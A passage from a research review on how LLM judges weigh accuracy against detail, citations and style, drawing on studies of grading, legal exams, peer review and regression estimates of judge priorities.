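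The correctness-first instruction removed the preference for citations, but Claude also declared a tie in 28.5% of the pairs with a missing step, even though the instruction allowed it to prefer the better-supported answer. It had chosen correctly in every one of those comparisons under the ordinary instruction, so it could evidently tell the answers apart. Claude may have seen the gap and stopped counting it, which would be a weighting failure, or the new wording may have made it pay less attention to the supporting steps. Mentions of the missing step in the rationales could help to settle this, but Zhao and colleagues searched the rationales only for words about sources and citations.

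That search did show that judges could notice citations without acting on them. Every sampled rationale for a cited answer's win mentioned sources or citations. But so did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's sampled rationales for ties on HotpotQA, compared with 40.1% of Claude's and 15.6% of DeepSeek's. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a difference between perceiving a cue and using it, which is the same distinction as that between detection and weighting, applied to an irrelevant merit instead of a flaw. They do not treat these keyword counts as evidence of cause.

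They also tested answers that were clearly wrong. One question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers give evidence that the two men were American, but the answer without citations says yes and the cited one says no. Judges chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time in the reported settings. The detailed figures come from a procedure that strips out the citations before the comparison, so they are weak evidence of how much the citations swayed judges. The errors were also conspicuous, since the wrong answer contradicted its own evidence, and judges might well choose an answer with a subtler mistake more often.

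The study is also evidence that judges do not simply prefer longer answers. When one of two otherwise equivalent HotpotQA answers contained filler with no citation structure, the judges chose the shorter answer in 92% to nearly 100% of comparisons. This seems to conflict with the ContextualJudgeBench result, where judges struggled to prefer the concise answer, but the two studies used different judges and different padding. Some of the padded answers in ContextualJudgeBench contain quotations from the documents, which look more useful than filler.

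A two-step procedure kept the benefit of the correctness-first instruction and avoided most of the lost distinctions. The judge model first rewrites both answers as records that omit the citations but list the supporting facts and any missing support, then compares the records. With this procedure, the three commercial judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of the pairs with a missing step. It cost more than five times as much as a single call. Zhao and colleagues caution that part of the judging may already happen in the first step, because the judge writes down what is missing. The result is still consistent with the idea that judges give a gap more weight once they have recorded it.

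### Unsupported specifics

False precision is more dangerous than a citation block because the detail can itself be the error. An answer that gives an exact date or product setting looks better informed than one that admits the evidence is thin. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, studied judges that rank four answers at once. In the prompt, they told the judge to rank by factual reliability and not to reward unsupported specifics. The judge had to score each answer, give a short rationale, and state whether the answer contained a major factual error or invented detail.

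GPT-5.4 ranked the best answer first on 86.0% of 300 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 86.3%. Huang and colleagues then ran the same prompt with the answers in seven different orders and combined the results. Accuracy rose to 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and 89.7% for Claude. Repeating the prompt with the answers in one fixed order gave little or no improvement.

They describe two patterns among the cases that shuffling corrected. In one, the single-order judge had chosen a polished answer whose precise settings, dates or claims about sources lacked solid support. In the other, it had chosen a broad, speculative answer over a narrower one that correctly said the evidence was limited or absent. Combining the orders recovered the safer answer in both.

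These cases are examples without counts, so they can't show how often unsupported detail wins, but they give some indication of why it does. If a judge had seen the invented detail and firmly valued it above accuracy, changing the order of the answers should not have mattered. The cases that shuffling corrected look more like close calls, in which a specific answer won only when it appeared in a favourable position. This reasoning doesn't apply to the errors that remained after shuffling.

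The published patterns do not include the judge's rationales for its mistaken choices, so they don't show whether it had noticed the missing support. The judge's statements about invented detail could show this directly. If the judge marked an answer as containing invented detail and still ranked it first, over a sound rival, it would have noticed the flaw without penalising it. Huang and colleagues use those statements to make the judge consider the problem, and do not report how often it ranked such an answer first.

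### Detail that hides an error

Extra detail can also stop a judge from recognising an error. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives the clearest evidence. It tested 14 judges that work with both images and text, showing them each answer first alone and then with an explanation. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, and called 23% "definitely correct".

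Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because verdicts vary and the test selected cases at one extreme. The study therefore included explanations that gave no support for the answer. With those, judges accepted only 10% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect, so the content of the explanation mattered. Explanations written to persuade worked no better on average than plain justifications.

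These judges were deciding whether the answer was correct, not whether it was good overall. When a judge called a wrong answer correct after reading the explanation, the explanation had changed its assessment of the facts. The result therefore doesn't show judges overriding errors they had already found. In a pairwise test, a judge could similarly identify an error in a plain answer but miss it in a more detailed one, which might make it appear to prefer detail over accuracy.

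Long answers also contain more claims to check. In ContextualJudgeBench, the accuracy of six strong judges generally fell as answers got longer, and longer answers reduced it more than longer source documents did. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found a similar problem in people who rated model answers over three rounds. Depth and the number of references raised their satisfaction even when an answer's credibility was doubtful, and they missed contradictions and factual errors because the information was dense.

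To show that detail outweighed a known error, a rationale would have to call an answer inaccurate and then prefer it for being more comprehensive. Neither the ContextualJudgeBench study, which checked only correct verdicts, nor the citation study, which searched only for words about sources, can provide a count of such rationales. *BiasScope* (2026), which identifies judges' biases automatically, describes a related case. A small Mistral model "initially chose answer1 for its conciseness, but upon further reflection, it chose answer2", which had a more detailed, step-by-step explanation. Detail outweighed a merit the judge had recognised in the shorter answer, but the description doesn't mention an error in the longer one, so the case doesn't show a judge ignoring a flaw it had detected.

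Even a full count of such rationales might miss cases, because judges don't always report what influenced their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels suggesting an expert author or a recent date could strongly shift verdicts, but the rationales almost never mentioned them. In the citation study, however, judges readily gave citations as a reason. A judge may therefore be biased toward detail even if its rationale never praises an answer's thoroughness.

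### Human preferences as a possible cause

LLM judges may have learned from people to favour detail. Developers train many models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They also use such choices to train reward models, which score answers during further training. If those people penalise factual errors too lightly, the models could learn to do the same.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides good evidence for the first part of this explanation. It compared people's overall preference scores with specific kinds of error. The scores reflected many kinds, but under-represented factuality and inconsistency. The study then varied how assertive and complex the answers were. People preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgements about which answers contained errors. They may therefore have given facts little weight in their overall scores partly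 because they did not recognise some errors.

Ordinary users also evidently reward length or style to some extent when they vote. Arena, which ranks models by letting people choose between two answers, has published a ranking that adjusts for both. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjustment does not measure errors, so it can't show that the longer answers were less accurate.

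*Position* (2026) suggests why people might reward inaccurate answers even though they want accurate ones. When people choose between answers on the spot, they tend to pick the one that feels right given what they already believe. A model trained on those choices will learn their misconceptions along with their tastes. The paper proposes setting a minimum standard for factual accuracy and measuring accuracy separately from human approval. It makes an argument about how preferences form and does not report an experiment on LLM judges.

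The evidence is weaker for LLM judges than for people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes a model's own answers more assertive, but it did not study reward models. ContextualJudgeBench provides indirect evidence from trained judges. On unanswerable questions, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B chose the correct refusal 48.0% of the time, while Skywork-70B, a model trained for judging, did so 11.2% of the time. On answerable questions, where refusing was wrong, Llama scored 59.6% and Skywork 82.4%. The 8B versions of both models show the same pattern.

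Skywork thus leaned more towards the substantive answer, whether or not it was right. Xu and colleagues suggest that training models as judges may have had this unintended effect. However, another trained judge, STEval-70B, scored 50.0% on answerable questions and 42.0% on unanswerable ones, so not all judge training produces such a strong lean. The comparison supports the idea that training can create the bias, but it does not show that the bias comes from people's neglect of factual errors, because it does not separate human preferences from everything else in the training data.

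Preferring a fuller answer is often right. Xu and colleagues' own standard ranks completeness above conciseness, and the annotators in the citation study overwhelmingly preferred answers with complete support. Someone planning a trip might reasonably choose a thorough guide with one wrong opening time over a single correct sentence. If people see an error and still prefer the answer that contains it, their choice is evidence of what they value. That choice is misleading if they missed the error, or if developers treat an overall preference as a measure of accuracy. For questions about doses of medicine, the standard may need to let one error decide the verdict, for instance by capping the score of any answer that contains it.

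Pushing judges hard towards accuracy can create other problems. The strictest instruction in the citation study required a tie whenever both answers reached the same correct result and differed only in matters such as citations, style or supporting detail. GPT-5.5 then declared ties in 98% of the pairs with a missing step, though it had decided almost all of them correctly under the ordinary instruction. Huang and colleagues warn that a judge focused on factuality may favour short, cautious answers and give too little credit to exploratory answers that are partly correct. During development, they tried deducting points a second time for errors and invented details that the judge had already taken into account. The extra deductions tended to punish cautious but incomplete answers too heavily.

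## Comparisons with expert grades

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the errors themselves or constructed the pairs of answers. They can also have an LLM judge grade ordinary work that experts have already graded, such as exam scripts or research papers. People or models made the errors in this work while trying to do the task well. The expert's mark also shows how large the penalty should be, whereas most planted-error experiments establish only that an error deserves some penalty.

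A judge and an expert can disagree for several reasons. The judge may have missed errors, it may be lenient in general and add a few points to everything, or it may have noticed a particular error and deducted too little for it. Only the last is a weighting failure, and overall agreement doesn't separate it from the other two. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Such figures help someone decide how far to trust a judge on a task, but they don't explain why it goes wrong.

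### Students' mathematics

*RealMath-Eval* uses 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. The researchers transcribed the answers and dropped those with transcription errors that might affect the mark. Experts then marked each answer and labelled the steps where it lost points.

The marking scheme is cumulative. A note of "3 points" beside a step in the reference solution means a student whose work is correct up to that step has earned 3 points in total. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer, the reference solution with its running totals, and instructions to award the highest total the student had reached.

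Experts also marked 224 solutions that smaller language models had written for the same problems. The table compares the judges' marks with the experts' on both sets.

| Judge | Same mark as expert, students' work | Same mark, models' work | Off by 2 or more points, students' work | Off by 2 or more, models' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
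| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A vague marking scheme can't explain the disagreement on students' work. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the marks were identical and none differed by 2 points or more. The percentages don't show how often the judges were too generous and how often too harsh, though.

The appendix prints four cases where Gemini's grade differed greatly from the expert's, and Gemini was too generous in all four. In one, students had to simplify a trigonometric function f(x), find f(0), the period and the intervals where the function increases, and then prove an inequality for x between −π/4 and π/4. In the second line of the simplification, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and so worked with the wrong function from then on. The expert gave 2 points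 out of 14, none of them for the second part.

Gemini found the mistake, called it a "Major Error" and gave the correct replacement, then awarded 11 points out of 14. It gave full credit for f(0) and the period, which the doubling does not change because the sine term is still zero at x = 0 and repeats just as often. It gave partial credit for the later steps under "error carried forward", a convention that awards points for work that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. It also noted that the wrong function happens to have the same minimum on the interval as the right one.

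That convention, which many examiners use and a student might think fairer, conflicts with a cumulative scheme, in which the running total stops at the first wrong step. By the standard in its prompt, Gemini deducted far too little for an error it had identified.

In another of the four cases, Gemini identified two faults in an answer about sequences. The student had checked only the first few terms instead of proving a general claim, and then added up a series incorrectly. Gemini took off 1 point for the missing proof and gave 4 out of 7 for the part with the wrong sum, for a total of 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5. The remaining two cases are different. In one, Gemini mistook a fragment for a complete alternative method. In the other, it noticed that the student had skipped some algebra but considered the step implied and gave full marks.

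So two cases directly support the paper's view that the fault lies more in scoring policy than in error detection. The researchers sorted all 64 answers on which Gemini was off by 2 points or more, and attributed 26 to the severity of the penalty for calculation mistakes, 20 to gaps in logic and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. This is weaker evidence for that view, because the 64 cases can't all count as noticed errors. The scheme had no category for an error that the judge missed, and its definition of a logical gap includes gaps that the model "overlooks". The prompt may also account for some of the last 18, because it told judges to focus on understanding over formatting.

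The results on model-written solutions also complicate the paper's view. All four judges agreed with the experts more often on the models' work than on the students', but a judge that always deducted too little would do so whoever had made the error. The difference could arise because students make more of the errors for which the judges' penalties differ from the scheme's. *RealMath-Eval* offers another explanation, which is that students' reasoning is less predictable to a language model. It used a small model to predict the next step in flawed passages, and the average score was 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models, with higher scores for more predictable steps. If that is why the judges did worse on the students' work, they may have misread it, which is closer to missing errors than to underweighting them.

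Two attempts to improve the prompt didn't establish why the models' marks differed from the experts'. Asking Gemini to verify every step before scoring should have helped if it was missing errors, but the share of marks off by 2 points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. However, the new prompt also asked whether later steps followed consistently from the first error, which could have encouraged Gemini to give credit that the marking scheme ruled out. Adding two marked answers to the same problem, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, left both Gemini and Qwen below 40% exact agreement on students' work.

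### A Polish legal exam

Errors that the LLM judge never named were much more prominent in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), which compared a judge with legal examiners. Three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a set of facts. The official committee marked the drafts out of 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also marked them, using the official criteria and a key with 12 points about the correct decision.

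| Author of the draft | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three drafts failed with the committee but would have passed comfortably with GPT-4o. The committee's best and worst marks were 29 points apart, and GPT-4o's were only 5 apart.

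GPT-4o's rationales mostly omitted the errors that the committee punished. The committee found that Claude's draft cited articles of law that do not exist, but GPT-4o described the draft's provisions as "correctly referenced", and its only criticism of them was that they needed more elaboration. In GPT-4.1's draft, the committee objected to an invented legal issue and a panel with the wrong number of members. GPT-4o criticized the headings, long sentences and undefined terms. It didn't mention the panel, although according to the key, a single member could hear the case.

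The exception is in Bielik's draft, for a case that depended on Article 107 of the procurement law. According to the key, paragraph 2 required the public buyer to ask a bidder to complete a faulty document. Bielik relied on paragraph 3, which concerns documents that a bidder may not supplement. GPT-4o wrote that the draft should have considered paragraph 2, but called this "a minor discrepancy" and gave 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. This is close to a noticed but unpenalised flaw, because the criterion was the correct choice and application of the law. It is less clear how large the penalty should have been, because the committee's zero also reflected the lack of any legal interpretation in the draft, and Karp and colleagues do not say how many points were deducted for the Article 107 mistake alone.

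GPT-4o also had to write the points for each criterion before listing the issues, so the Article 107 complaint could not have influenced the 28 points.

These marks only partly fit a pattern of general leniency. GPT-4o was stricter than the committee on the structure of GPT-4.1's draft, giving it 15 out of 20 where the committee gave 18, and it nearly matched the committee on the language of two drafts. Most of the extra points it gave were for law and facts. But the comparison covers only three drafts and one older model as judge. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, which might have made it harsher, although its members said the drafts differed too much from human candidates' work for this to matter.

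*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of university teaching, also points to missed errors. It reports that LLM feedback detected only 5–7% of students' misconceptions, substantially fewer than human instructors did. The feedback could be accurate about what a student had left out but was much less reliable about what they had misunderstood. Its tone was positive regardless of the answer's quality.

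### Leniency depends on the model and the prompt

Some LLM judges give generally higher marks than human graders. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was more lenient than both the human raters and a machine-learning model trained for the scoring task.

Peer review shows how much this varies between models. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, which are harder to get. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median rating was 6 for rejected papers and 8 for accepted ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human reviewers each had medians of 4 and 6.

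Gemini seems generally lenient, since it rated all three groups of papers higher than the human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but were harsher on papers accepted as talks. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models and found a similar split. Most of the models overrated papers, especially those in the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, but GPT-5.4 and its smaller version underrated them.

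The models also used a narrower part of the scale. None gave a 0 or a 10, while human reviewers gave both. No model rated talks significantly higher than posters, whereas the median human rating was 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This comparison favours people somewhat, because each human figure averages several reviewers while each model gave one rating from six permitted values, and because the conference had used the human ratings in making its decisions.

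Prompts can shift leniency as well. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested models on 570 students' computer-vision exams, each of which two people had marked. A short instruction to grade strictly pushed 14 of 17 open models at least 8 points out of 35 away from the human marks on average, and three of them stopped grading. The leading closed models also shifted, but far less. A gap measured under a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt's tone as much as how the judge treats any particular error.

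The best of their 171 set-ups differed from the human marks by 1.64 points on average, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. Choosing the best of so many probably makes the result look a little better than it is, because some of the agreement may be luck. Still, LLM graders can sometimes agree with experts at least as closely as experts agree with each other. A gap of 2 points would also mean much less on this exam than on the mathematics answers, where two people almost always gave the same mark.

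### When reviewers see the same weaknesses

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also sorted the weaknesses in the reviews into 14 themes. Human and LLM reviewers raised several of the same major concerns, but LLMs complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, and people complained more often about computing costs. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the models raised clarity problems 14 to 20 percentage points less often than people did. These counts don't measure how much each problem affected the reviewers' ratings.

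*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) gives examples in which the reasons do match the scores. The study tests AIPR, a commercial reviewing tool that Georgantas founded and runs. AIPR asks a model to score five qualities of a paper and calculates a weighted average out of 100. It used GPT-5.4 to score 100 ICLR papers, and the conference had rejected all 15 of the lowest-scoring ones.

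AIPR and the human reviewers identified the same serious flaws in three rejected papers, which AIPR scored near the bottom of its range. For one paper, AIPR pointed out that most experiments used an artificial three-year timeline assembled from unrelated video clips, and that the paper did not measure how much its results depended on this. A human reviewer asked how clips of 931 different people had become one person's diary. For another paper, both found that the experiments included too few competing methods.

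AIPR also made mistakes. It gave 77 to a rejected paper that human reviewers had criticised as a fairly trivial combination of existing methods. The weakness AIPR reported was instead that some claims were too strong for the evidence. It gave 74 to a paper accepted as a talk, objecting that the theory rested on assumptions that didn't support its broader claims. A human reviewer also called the theory "a bit specious" but gave the paper 10 out of 10, forgiving the flaw because of the paper's other merits.

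That is not a weighting failure, because the conference, unlike the mathematics scheme, had no rule for how much such a flaw should count. There are only a few examples, and Georgantas chose them. The plan for analysing the scores was public before the scores were compared with the outcomes, but the study does not report how often the tool's reasons matched those of the human reviewers.

### Data that would separate the explanations

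Scores alone can reveal general leniency. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates how strict each rater is while allowing for the quality of the work. In that study, raters score summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The model assumes that

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's strictness, δ is how hard it is to earn high scores on the criterion being rated, and τ is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up. A judge that is lenient about everything has a low ρ. The study fits the model separately to human and LLM raters. If accuracy's δ, relative to the other criteria, were lower for LLMs than for people, the LLMs would be lenient about accuracy in particular.

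This can be hard to measure when a judge's scores for different qualities all follow one general impression, and *Beyond Score Accuracy* found that they largely do. The formula also has no term for whether the judge noticed an error, so it can't separate missed errors from underweighted ones.

That takes the rationales, or a separate question about each error. For one kind of error, the three explanations predict different patterns if each is the only cause at work:

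| Cause of the gap | Similar work without the error | Work where the judge names the error | Work where the judge doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Agrees with expert | Agrees with expert | Too generous |
| General leniency | Too generous | Too generous | Too generous |
| Too little weight on this error | Agrees with expert | Too generous | Few such cases |

The work without the error should still have other faults. A judge can't give more than full marks, so even a very lenient one would appear accurate on perfect work.

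*RealMath-Eval* has most of the data for such a test, because its experts labelled the steps where each student lost points. Researchers could check whether Gemini's rationale identifies the error at each of those steps, then compare its deduction with the expert's. For the 64 large disagreements, this would give a count instead of two examples. The same check on the model-written solutions would show whether Gemini agrees with the experts more often there because it finds more errors or because it deducts more for the errors it finds.

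## Estimates of how much weight judges give each quality

Comparing a judge's deductions with an expert's requires experts and covers one kind of error at a time. Researchers can also estimate a judge's weights from its own choices. They ask the judge separately which of two answers is more correct, which is more detailed and so on, and also which is better overall. Then they calculate the weights on the separate qualities that best predict the overall choices. A quality gets a large weight if the judge's overall choice tends to match its choice on that quality when the other qualities stay the same.

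### The model and a worked example

In the JudgeProfile study, Cao and colleagues estimate prioritisation, their counterpart to weighting, separately from perception, their counterpart to detection. They use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. For each judge,

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is the judge's comparison of the two answers on one of 87 qualities. It is +1 if the judge finds more of the quality in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 if it gives no clear answer. Each w is the weight of that quality, which is negative for something undesirable such as harmfulness. The constant b captures any lean towards A that the qualities do not explain. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%.

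In an invented example, a judge finds answer A more correct but answer B more detailed and more complete. Its weights are 1.0 for correctness, 0.8 for detail and 0.7 for completeness, and b is zero. The total is 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.5, which gives A a 38% chance of winning. If the weight on correctness doubles to 2.0 and the judge's three comparisons stay the same, the total becomes +0.5 and A's chance rises to 62%.

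With the original weights, a judge that saw no difference in correctness would have a total of −1.5 and would choose A 18% of the time. A judge that chooses B could therefore have missed A's advantage or given it too little weight, and the method needs the separate questions to tell which.

### How far judges agree on separate qualities

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. They had 21 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, judge the answers on 87 qualities, including factual accuracy, detail, empathy and humour. Each judge compared every pair on every quality twice, once in each order, which took 182.7 million calls. A comparison counted only if the judge named the same answer both times.

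Swapping the order of the answers is a stricter test than repeating the question. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that had a reliability above 0.95 when they repeated a test but still strongly favoured one position in the prompt.

Pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner. These figures exclude two small judges that picked whichever answer appeared second about 80% of the time. Including them lowers the first figure to 83.6%.

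In one pair of answers to a request for the best home workout, answer A says that the best routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while answer B lists exercises. All 19 main judges found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found A more insightful. The judges resolved this trade-off differently, with 8 preferring A and 11 preferring B.

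However, the 85.9% covers only clear differences, and both judges gave a consistent answer in just 22% of possible comparisons. When Cao and colleagues used each judge's first answer without checking the reverse order, agreement on qualities across all matched pairs was 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% agreement on overall winners. On a measure that corrects for chance, judges agreed less about qualities than about winners when "no clear answer" was counted as a judgment. Judges therefore often disagree about whether a difference exists.

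To look for differences in weighting more directly, Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges both made clear comparisons on at least 20 of the same qualities and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% of cases where they disagreed on at least one quality. Some of the 14.5% probably reflects differences in perception that the selection missed, because the judges could still differ on the other 67 qualities or on how large a difference was. When the selection required 40 shared comparisons, the judges chose different winners in only 7.5% of cases, though this stricter requirement also favors pairs with more obvious differences.

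Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Seven raters compared 23 pairs of answers, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21, two raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on the separate qualities 92.8% of the time. In a case about choosing a stand mixer, all the raters agreed on the three qualities they were asked about, but their overall votes split evenly. The researchers picked the cases by hand and asked about only two or three qualities in each, so the study shows that the pattern occurs in people but not how common it is.

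The majority of raters and the majority of models agreed on 54 of the 55 comparisons of qualities, but they agreed on the winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where most raters chose the same one. In those cases, at least, the models identified much the same differences as people did but often weighted them differently.

### Disagreement about accuracy

Average agreement is high partly because many of the 87 qualities are easy to see and matter little. The table covers all 21 judges. A relative weight of 1 is the average for the 87 qualities. The table omits the sign of each weight, so a large weight can mean that a quality counts heavily against an answer, as harmfulness does.

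| Quality | Relative weight | Agreement when judges choose the same winner | Agreement when they choose different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Strategy quality | 2.96 | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Hallucination rate | 2.30 | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Completeness | 1.29 | 93.1% | 81.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 86.9% | 64.2% |
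| Detail level | 0.65 | 94.4% | 92.5% |

When judges choose different winners, they nearly always agree about which answer is more detailed, but they agree about which is more accurate only 64.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many of these disagreements therefore involve a disagreement about the facts, which better weights alone would not resolve.

If correctness often decides the verdict, selecting judges that reached different verdicts also selects judges that disagreed about correctness, so some drop in agreement is expected. In that sense, the drop suggests that correctness carries weight. But a judge could also call an answer more accurate because it favors it for other reasons.

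A judge that misses a flaw can look like one that noticed it but gave it little weight. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. One reply explains that a language model has no sense of response time and offers help with setting an alarm. The other promises the reminder. The benchmark labels the first reply as better, presumably because the chatbot cannot keep the promise, but 11 of the 21 judges preferred the second reply.

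Seventeen judges found the first reply more open about its limitations, and none said the opposite. But 20 of the 21 also found the other reply, the promise, better grounded. Judges that preferred the promise seem to have noticed the first reply's admission without concluding that the promise was false, so their preference doesn't show that they recognised the problem and gave it too little weight.

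Another test points towards perception. The fitted models predicted the 19 main judges' overall choices with an average accuracy of 82.2%. Replacing a judge's comparisons with different ones lowered this to 73.9%, while replacing its weights with another judge's lowered it only to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues caution that the two replacements differ in size, so the result does not measure how much each stage contributes to disagreement.

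### Whether judges favour correctness or style

The weights differ between judges. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of the data and got very similar results, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. A simulation in which all the judges had identical weights gave 0.94, so estimation error explains little of the difference. When they estimated every judge's weights from the same majority view of the qualities, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

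On average, though, final-answer correctness has about six times the weight of detail. This seems to conflict with the detail bias in earlier experiments. The discrepancy may partly be because detail shares its influence with several near-synonyms among the 87 qualities, including specificity, depth and elaboration. Detail can also affect more verdicts, since judges gave a consistent answer about which response was more detailed in 66.6% of cases, but about which had the more correct final answer in only 34.9%. When a judge sees no difference in correctness, its weight has no effect, however large.

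*Reliability without Validity* also found little sign of a general preference for length. Its measure of verbosity bias stayed below 0.011 for every judge under a single pairwise rubric. This suggests that length by itself need not carry much weight, although judges may still prefer answers that look better informed.

The 2024 study *Style Outweighs Substance* reached a very different estimate. It used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's. The researchers told each judge to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before choosing a winner. They then measured how closely the score for each criterion tracked the overall score, averaging the results over four judges.

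| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The study concludes that judges implicitly reweight the criteria, favouring style and completeness and nearly ignoring conciseness. But these correlations don't measure how much weight judges give each criterion, because they compare the scores of whole models, and a model that writes well usually also makes fewer mistakes. Style could correlate almost perfectly with the overall score even if judges mainly rewarded correctness, as long as the same models did well on both. The prompt also gave no order of priority, so a judge that put style first would not have broken a stated rule.

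In a second experiment, the researchers took the best-scoring model's answers and altered one important fact in each. They also had GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this experiment, rewrite the answers to be repetitive, very short or sarcastic. The wrong facts lowered the model's score by 13%, repetition by 8%, shortening by 63% and sarcasm by 96%.

These penalties are out of proportion to how much most users care about accuracy and tone, but the changes are hard to compare. Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the factual error could be one line in a long answer. In an answer about building a chatbot, for instance, the researchers reversed a single piece of advice about keeping data in a consistent format. They also told GPT-4o-mini to remove helpful tips when it shortened answers, so the short versions may have lost useful content. The published penalties apply to the overall score, so readers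 cannot tell from them whether the judge noticed the wrong facts.

### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

If a judge combines its criterion scores in a regular way, those scores should predict its verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto with the same five criteria. The judge gave all its criterion scores and its overall verdict in a single reply. They then fitted

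overall score = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

where each f is the score for one criterion, each β is its weight, β₀ is a constant and ε is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, in case a low score on one criterion changed how much another mattered. The flexible version explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variation.

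Even with the better of the two versions, the criteria left 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 44.6% of the variation in GPT-3.5-Turbo's unexplained. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the unexplained share was 51.9% with reasoning switched on and about 60% with it off. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% with reasoning and between 87.4% and 90.5% without. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their own rubric.

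The figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look. The judge's instructions were to consider how much each criterion should count for the task, and whether any fault deserved a heavier penalty. A judge that followed these instructions well might put correctness first for a medical question and style first for a poem. A single set of weights would then predict its verdicts badly, even though each verdict followed from the criteria.

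Missing scores may also account for some of the unexplained variation. When the software could not find a score in a judge's reply, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores and 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the set-up. DeepSeek's verdicts were also the hardest to explain.

The criteria were hard to tell apart because judges ranked models in much the same order on each. Most correlations between these rankings were above 0.93, so a model that ranked higher on style usually ranked higher on correctness too. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of models.

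Averaging hides most of the irregularity in individual verdicts. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the same five criteria explained at least 99.8% of the variation. This helps explain the near-perfect correlation for style in the 2024 study, which also compared whole models. Readers can infer very little from such a figure about why a judge preferred a particular answer.

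### Three attempts to change the weights

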